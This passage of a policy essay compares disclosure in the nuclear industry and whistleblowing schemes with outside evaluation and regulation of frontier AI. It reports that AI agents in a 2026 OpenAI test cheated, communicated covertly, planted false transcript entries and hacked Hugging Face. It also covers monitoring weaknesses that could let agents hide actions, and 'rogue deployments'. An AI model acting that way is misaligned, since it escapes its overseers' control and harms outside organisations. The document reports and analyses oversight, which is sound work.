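Neighbours of a plant have a strong argument against this secrecy. People in New York state who objected to it at the Nine Mile Point plant argued that INPO was evaluating the plant in place of the NRC, so INPO's reports should be as public as the NRC's. Someone who lives ten miles from a reactor cannot find out that the industry has graded it 4. Public Citizen, a consumer group, requested documents about INPO under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 1984 the NRC released many of them but withheld 18. The dispute over INPO's own reports ended in 1992, when a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sending them.

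Nobody has tested how much less candid plant staff would be if the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) made its grades public. Between the 1980s and 2010, American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns and their rate of radiation accidents fell by a factor of six. These improvements may not be due to INPO alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also tightened its rules and put inspectors at every site. Since 2000 the NRC has published its own findings on each plant, so neighbours have some information, which makes INPO's secrecy easier to defend. It would be much harder to defend if INPO were the only inspector, or if it could keep a plant's failings from the NRC.

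The oil industry had no such arrangement. Its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote technical standards and also lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator" that nearly every company could meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies worked in both.

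### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholders' lawsuits, dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. This was often not the person newspapers later called the whistleblower. They credit Enron's exposure to a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

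| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's own industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The paper counts 27 employee cases, only 12.5 per cent of 216, so the shares seem to leave out frauds that companies revealed themselves. Even so, employees exposed more frauds than the auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job was to find them. Auditors have to search for fraud, but employees may come across it in their ordinary work.

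Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had been forced out or had their duties changed significantly. That is about 14 people out of 17, too few for the exact percentage to mean much, and all of them had weighed the risk and decided to speak. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting fraud at Xerox, said he would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Journalists who broke such stories tended to get better jobs. In 2002 Congress gave employees of listed companies legal protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues, who had only about two years of data from after the change, found no sign that more employees came forward.

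### Do rewards work?

Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in their sample and 14 per cent of those in other industries. The difference remained when they allowed for regulation and the number of management layers in each company. In the three cases that had settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

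The comparison is between industries, so something else about healthcare could explain part of the difference. Nurses and doctors, for example, may feel a stronger duty to speak. Later work supports the same conclusion, however. When some federal appeals courts interpreted the Act more generously, people in those regions filed more suits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. Medicare records from 1999 to 2016 show that suspect billing fell substantially after the biggest successful cases, with no sign of harm to patients' health. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee suggesting that similar state laws also deter fraud.

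Critics object that large rewards invite weak claims from people hoping for a settlement. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholders' lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere, but that is only weak evidence about whistleblowers' own suits. The court rulings are better evidence, because the government is unlikely to have joined more of the suits if the extra ones had been worthless. Weak tips are still a problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which has run a reward scheme since 2011, received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

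Paying a share of the money recovered discourages hopeless claims, because they earn nothing. Speaking up pays if:

chance of success × share × money recovered > cost to the whistleblower

Suppose an accountant would lose $2 million in future earnings by reporting a fraud, expects a 20 per cent share of any money recovered, and thinks the case has a one in four chance of success. The government would have to recover more than $40 million to make reporting worthwhile. The scheme therefore mainly attracts people who know of very large frauds. It offers nothing to an engineer who warns of a danger before it has hurt anyone, because there is no money to recover.

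Few whistleblowers seem to make this calculation at the start. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had brought cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked for the company they accused, 18 had first tried to get it to fix the problem. Bankhead (2010) reports that many thought the payment did not match what they had given up. Hickey points out in *Incentivizing Whistleblowing in the United States* that rewards remain mainly an American practice. There is therefore little evidence on how they would work where lawsuits are rarer and smaller.

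### When secrecy helps the truth

NASA keeps the pilot's name secret but tells everyone about the hazard. INPO tells its members about the hazard without letting the public know which plant was involved. The vinyl chloride producers who agreed to hide their rat experiments kept the hazard itself secret. The public loses almost nothing under NASA's arrangement, because a confusing chart is equally dangerous no matter which pilot misread it. It loses more under INPO's, because people who live near a badly run reactor need to know which one it is.

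Keeping names secret works best for honest mistakes that many people make. An investigator learns little from any one of these mistakes, the person who made it is usually the only witness, and punishing that person would not prevent the next one. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to want the truth known, because they are aboard the aircraft.

Companies will police each other in private only if one firm's failure hurts the rest. A meltdown anywhere would have damaged every nuclear company, and nobody could have hidden it. Among vinyl chloride makers, one firm's disclosure would have hurt the others. Their workers' cancers took years to appear, so a private group of producers had strong reasons to keep quiet and little reason to expel a member for doing so.

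Someone who knows of deliberate concealment needs a way to bypass the managers responsible and reach a body that can demand the files. Confidentiality can still protect that person at first. False Claims Act suits begin under seal, which gives the government time to investigate before the company finds out. But the finding has to become public eventually, so the body should not promise the company secrecy. When a firm may only have been careless, a time limit on secrecy can allow for both confidentiality and disclosure. The American audit regulator, for example, gives firms a year before it publishes its criticisms. At Peach Bottom, a one-year limit would have made INPO's concerns public more than a year before the NRC closed the plant.

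## What can outsiders learn about the risks of frontier AI?

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of frontier AI comes from the companies that develop it. They publish their own test results, decide which incidents to report and set the terms on which outsiders may examine their models. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (models that use software to carry out long tasks) got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. They published a detailed account of what the agents had done, but they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

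### Tests before release, and their limits

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. The developer picks the tests and writes the summary, so, like Milgrom's salesman, it can show its best results. Some system cards also summarise tests by outside organisations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the terms for external testers. OpenAI offers them money or free use of its models, though some decline. This compensation never depends on the results, but testers sign non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI must approve what they publish. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract, so a tester who signed such a contract would need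 OpenAI's permission to disclose its restrictions.

Outside testers can find flaws that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary test in which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The center's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

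A test just before release comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before they sell them, and the risk then depends partly on how closely the company monitors them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to some internal models, data and staff, can examine both how models are developed and how the company monitors them. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument.

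A risk report can cover a company's whole use of AI instead of a single model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covered four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| Channel | Who decides what to examine | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Incident disclosure | The developer, or a victim that notices | Whoever investigates | The developer or the victim |
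| Outside test before release | The tester, within the access it gets | The developer, unless the tester refuses payment | The tester, with the developer's approval |
| METR's risk report | METR, using what companies agree to share | METR, which accepts free use of models but no fee | METR, but companies can withhold their own information |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | Varies; OpenAI supplies tools and computing | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions |

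### Who disclosed the Hugging Face attack?

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). That was eight days after the attack ended, which is very fast compared with the decades that cigarette makers took. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could have kept only its own part in it secret.

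Earlier warning signs took longer to come out. OpenAI later told a security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its internal systems. These dates do not show when OpenAI's staff first noticed, so ignorance may explain the delay just as well as concealment. The company did report some problems unprompted. On 20 July, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests had not caught, and that it had paused internal access to the model.

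Other disclosures followed. On 30 July Anthropic, a rival developer, announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the announcement. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that the later admissions also included the hacking of an Australian government website.

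Hugging Face could examine its own computers and publish what it found. An organisation that doesn't notice a break-in has to wait for the developer to tell it. If it is a public body that holds citizens' records, those citizens cannot protect themselves until they are told too.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work there that evening. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

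Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents given one of these looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of agents on the message board in the thousands, which is higher than the investigators' count.

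For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI's staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and included agents that had used the main message board. To check for remaining gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. This check was the strongest part of their method because it did not rely on OpenAI's word, much as the engineers in Gujarat did not rely on the auditors' word.

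The extra visits also let the investigators correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought the name of an important agent referred to a phase of a project. They probably would not have caught that error in a two-day investigation.

There was much the investigators could not verify. They couldn't question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. But agents had planted false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly as obvious small experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler false entries.

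The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the intruders had got or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for independent investigations to include root causes, and thought such investigations could take weeks or months. The public therefore learned far more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI could have stopped them.

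### AI agents reading about AI agents

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

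Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the assistants made errors they did not catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agent's conduct look better than it was. The investigators noticed no case in which it deliberately misled them, but they could not rule this out. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Greenblatt said its output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

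These weaknesses probably affect the account of the agents' motives more than the broad outline of events. A person can confirm that a message exists, but deciding why an agent sent it takes a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues think that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they couldn't have covered so much material in the time they had without AI. A model from another company might have been less biased, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its transcripts.

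### Who approves the findings?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' published report. It let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. But they could state whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said none had, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

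METR had less freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its post opened with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR said it had not changed its conclusions and had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

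METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of misbehaviour, because this suggested the company would also catch worse problems. A few weeks later, agents running the same model took part in the attack. An assessor who relies on a company's own list of incidents can't learn about those the company has overlooked or left out. METR recognised a version of this problem in the same post, writing that checking whether models had learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems.

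For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. They could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR told readers about these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

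A company could also leave at any point before it had approved its own information for publication, and METR would not reveal that it had left. As in Dye's model, readers then learn little from a company's silence, because they cannot tell whether it withdrew after a bad result or never took part.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and both got unusually deep access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code, but had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. This time the researchers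 couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they did not verify this.

An evaluator that refuses a fee is still not independent, because the company also controls access. METR admits that its need for good relations with developers led it to offer the silent exit and to accept some redactions it might otherwise have contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for telling readers about the pressure, since they would have looked more independent if they had kept quiet about it.

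### The four agreements of November 2026

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said these also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

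| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful actions | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement |
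| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research negotiated the most detailed publication rights. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms in full. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact anything simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.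 These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 contract, whose terms were confidential.

Outside evaluators had already proposed standards for such agreements. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the five conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research published its own principles on 30 September, which centre on testing specific claims and reporting the results publicly. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo also wants evaluators to have the same access as an employee, including to records a developer would rather hide.

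| Standard | What it asks for | What the November agreements provide |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's pledge | Employee-like access | Some of the models, code, data and records that OpenAI's researchers use, but not its internal messages |
| Forum, on independence | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them and no pay that depends on findings | Four outside organisations, though Goodfire will help to debug models as well as assess them |
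| Forum, on range of views | Several evaluators, free to report where they disagree | Several evaluators, but each with a different subject |
| Forum, on openness | Publication of findings and evidence after limited redactions, and direct contact with the company's board | Publication after redactions, which Apollo may describe |
| Forum, on protection | Safeguards against retaliation, and secure funding | For Apollo, a ban on redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable |
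| Forum, on access | The access of highly privileged employees, and private talks with relevant staff | For Apollo, talks with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Apollo's principles and its case for access | Public reports on specific claims, with an employee's access | Public reports on four claims, with access limited to agreed models and periods |

### Is this employee-like access?

Critics say OpenAI's outside assessors have too little access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks these conversations matter because they show assessors what they have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts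 Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. An employee worried about a danger would therefore have to reveal this to OpenAI, whereas NASA's reporting system lets pilots report concerns without revealing them to their employers.

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, this was ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw its dealings with outside evaluators firsthand.

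The limits on scope may matter more than the lack of Slack. OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

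One of the claims that Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A claim that something never happened is hard to check from part of the record. Let s be the share of sessions that an assessor reads, chosen at random, and k the number of sessions that contain an attempt. The chance of missing every attempt is:

(1 − s)ᵏ

If there are five attempts and Apollo reads 10 per cent of the sessions, it has a 59 per cent chance of missing all of them. If it reads half, the chance falls to 3 per cent. If the company picks the sessions, these odds no longer apply, because the company could leave out the worst ones without anyone knowing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

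OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists three grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo: technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property.

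Developers have some reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who visits several of them could carry one company's secrets to another. But the Forum's conditions already allow redactions to protect trade secrets, customers' data and security. The absence of an agreed standard is a weaker excuse, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Altman had chosen the words "employee-like access" himself. A short trial is still a reasonable start, provided that OpenAI widens access afterwards.

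### What Anthropic, Google and Meta have done

Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators first, but TecnoAndroid reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on the idea. Anthropic had tried something similar earlier in 2026, when, according to Wiblin, it let an outside tester work inside the company for three weeks. The tester imagined that he was a hostile version of Anthropic's model Claude and looked for ways to run AI agents without anyone noticing. METR used some of the findings in its Frontier Risk Report. The exercise tested one company's defences and gave the tester no continuing role.

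Google and Meta also gave METR access to internal models for that report. According to the Forum's letter, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, have publicly supported embedding outside evaluators. Their support commits them to little until they sign agreements that settle who may read what. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, and wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

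## What powers and staff do AI regulators have?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission has the legal power to test a frontier AI developer's models and to fine the developer for refusing access. American regulators depend mostly on what developers publish, report or volunteer. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements while Congress considers several competing bills. The British and American agencies that test models have yearly budgets that OpenAI would spend on research in less than three days.

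### Laws already in force

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers, unlike drug companies, don't need approval before release.

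The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The legislature did not name any tests or require an outside audit, so a developer with an undemanding framework can easily comply. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

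Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. An incident counts if it is one of the following:

- a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a death or injury after loss of control of a model
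- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the last description. Whether it did is debatable. Some agents planted false entries in their transcripts, and the test measured hacking, not deception. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

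The public cannot request developers' incident reports under California's public records law, because the legislature exempted them. The rules on published documents are better, because a developer that redacts one must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

### Laws that take effect later

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois modeled its law on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first American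 law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits would work. This is the engrossed bill, which predates the text the governor signed, so details may have changed. From 2028, a developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had complied with the law and followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the copy for state officials could also contain redactions.

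These terms prevent a developer from paying more for a favorable report, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year. Gujarat's reform took that choice away from factories. The Illinois audit would also examine whether the developer kept its promises, which is easier to check than whether the model is safe.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says that by January 2028 a state agency must act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risks. The official summary doesn't mention any requirement that developers use them. An early draft gave developers an incentive to do so by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the legislature dropped this provision.

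CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling any audit the law covers. They must not have interests that would impair their independence. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer soon afterwards.

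| Law | Duty to test | Duty to report incidents | Outside audit | Whistleblower protection | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No yearly audit, but the AI Office can evaluate models or appoint experts | Yes, under the EU's general directive | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
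| California SB 53 | Only under the developer's own framework | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | No | Yes, for safety staff | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | No | No | State designates qualified bodies | None in the summary | None in the summary | State must act by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | Auditors must register | Yes, for auditors' staff | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |
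| New York RAISE Act | Only under the developer's own framework | 72 hours | No | None of its own | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) | Only under the developer's own framework | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Yearly, by an auditor the developer hires | Yes, for safety staff | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

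Most of these duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is small. The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

### Which employees can speak?

The special protection in California and Illinois covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds a danger would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. The EU's directive is broader and also protects contractors and former staff.

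California's SB 53 protects safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to outside assessors, so an OpenAI employee who took a concern to Apollo Research would need protection from another law. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Illinois bill would require them to send monthly updates to anyone who used the channel and to show the reports to directors every quarter, withholding a report from any director accused in it.

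Unlike the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, none of these laws pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since May 2025, but the committee responsible has not taken it up for amendment and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### What American companies have agreed to

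On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence or permit for new models, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The government did not publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what they do when a model fails. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework.

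On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls, and put an independent board committee in charge of the response. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably gain from rules requiring accredited assessors, but she is right about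 the gap. OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors, for example, differ widely in length, subject and rights to publish.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

No federal law gives an American agency specific power to block the release of a frontier model. Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed different ways to create that power.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with other members. The bill would require independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, among other things, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA)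 review whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Who can stop a release | Does state law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | As introduced, it bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
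| American AI Security Act | The NSA, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | In effect the NSA, since release generally depends on following its recommendations | MeriTalk reports no override |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports would not |

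Only Gottheimer and Lawler's bill requires the government to review every covered model before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. But if the NSA missed its review deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, much as the 1938 law let a drug company start selling after 60 days. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence, so it might want to use or conceal a model's abilities that it was supposed to warn about.

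The other proposals require proof that a disaster is close. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act only against "an imminent catastrophic risk", but the order could cover development and internal use as well as release. Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near, threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary officials, but a judge needs evidence, and much of it would be in the developer's files. The draft partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to report an imminent risk directly to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Anthropic is not a neutral adviser,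 because it would be subject to its own bill and would benefit from not having to comply with different state laws.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

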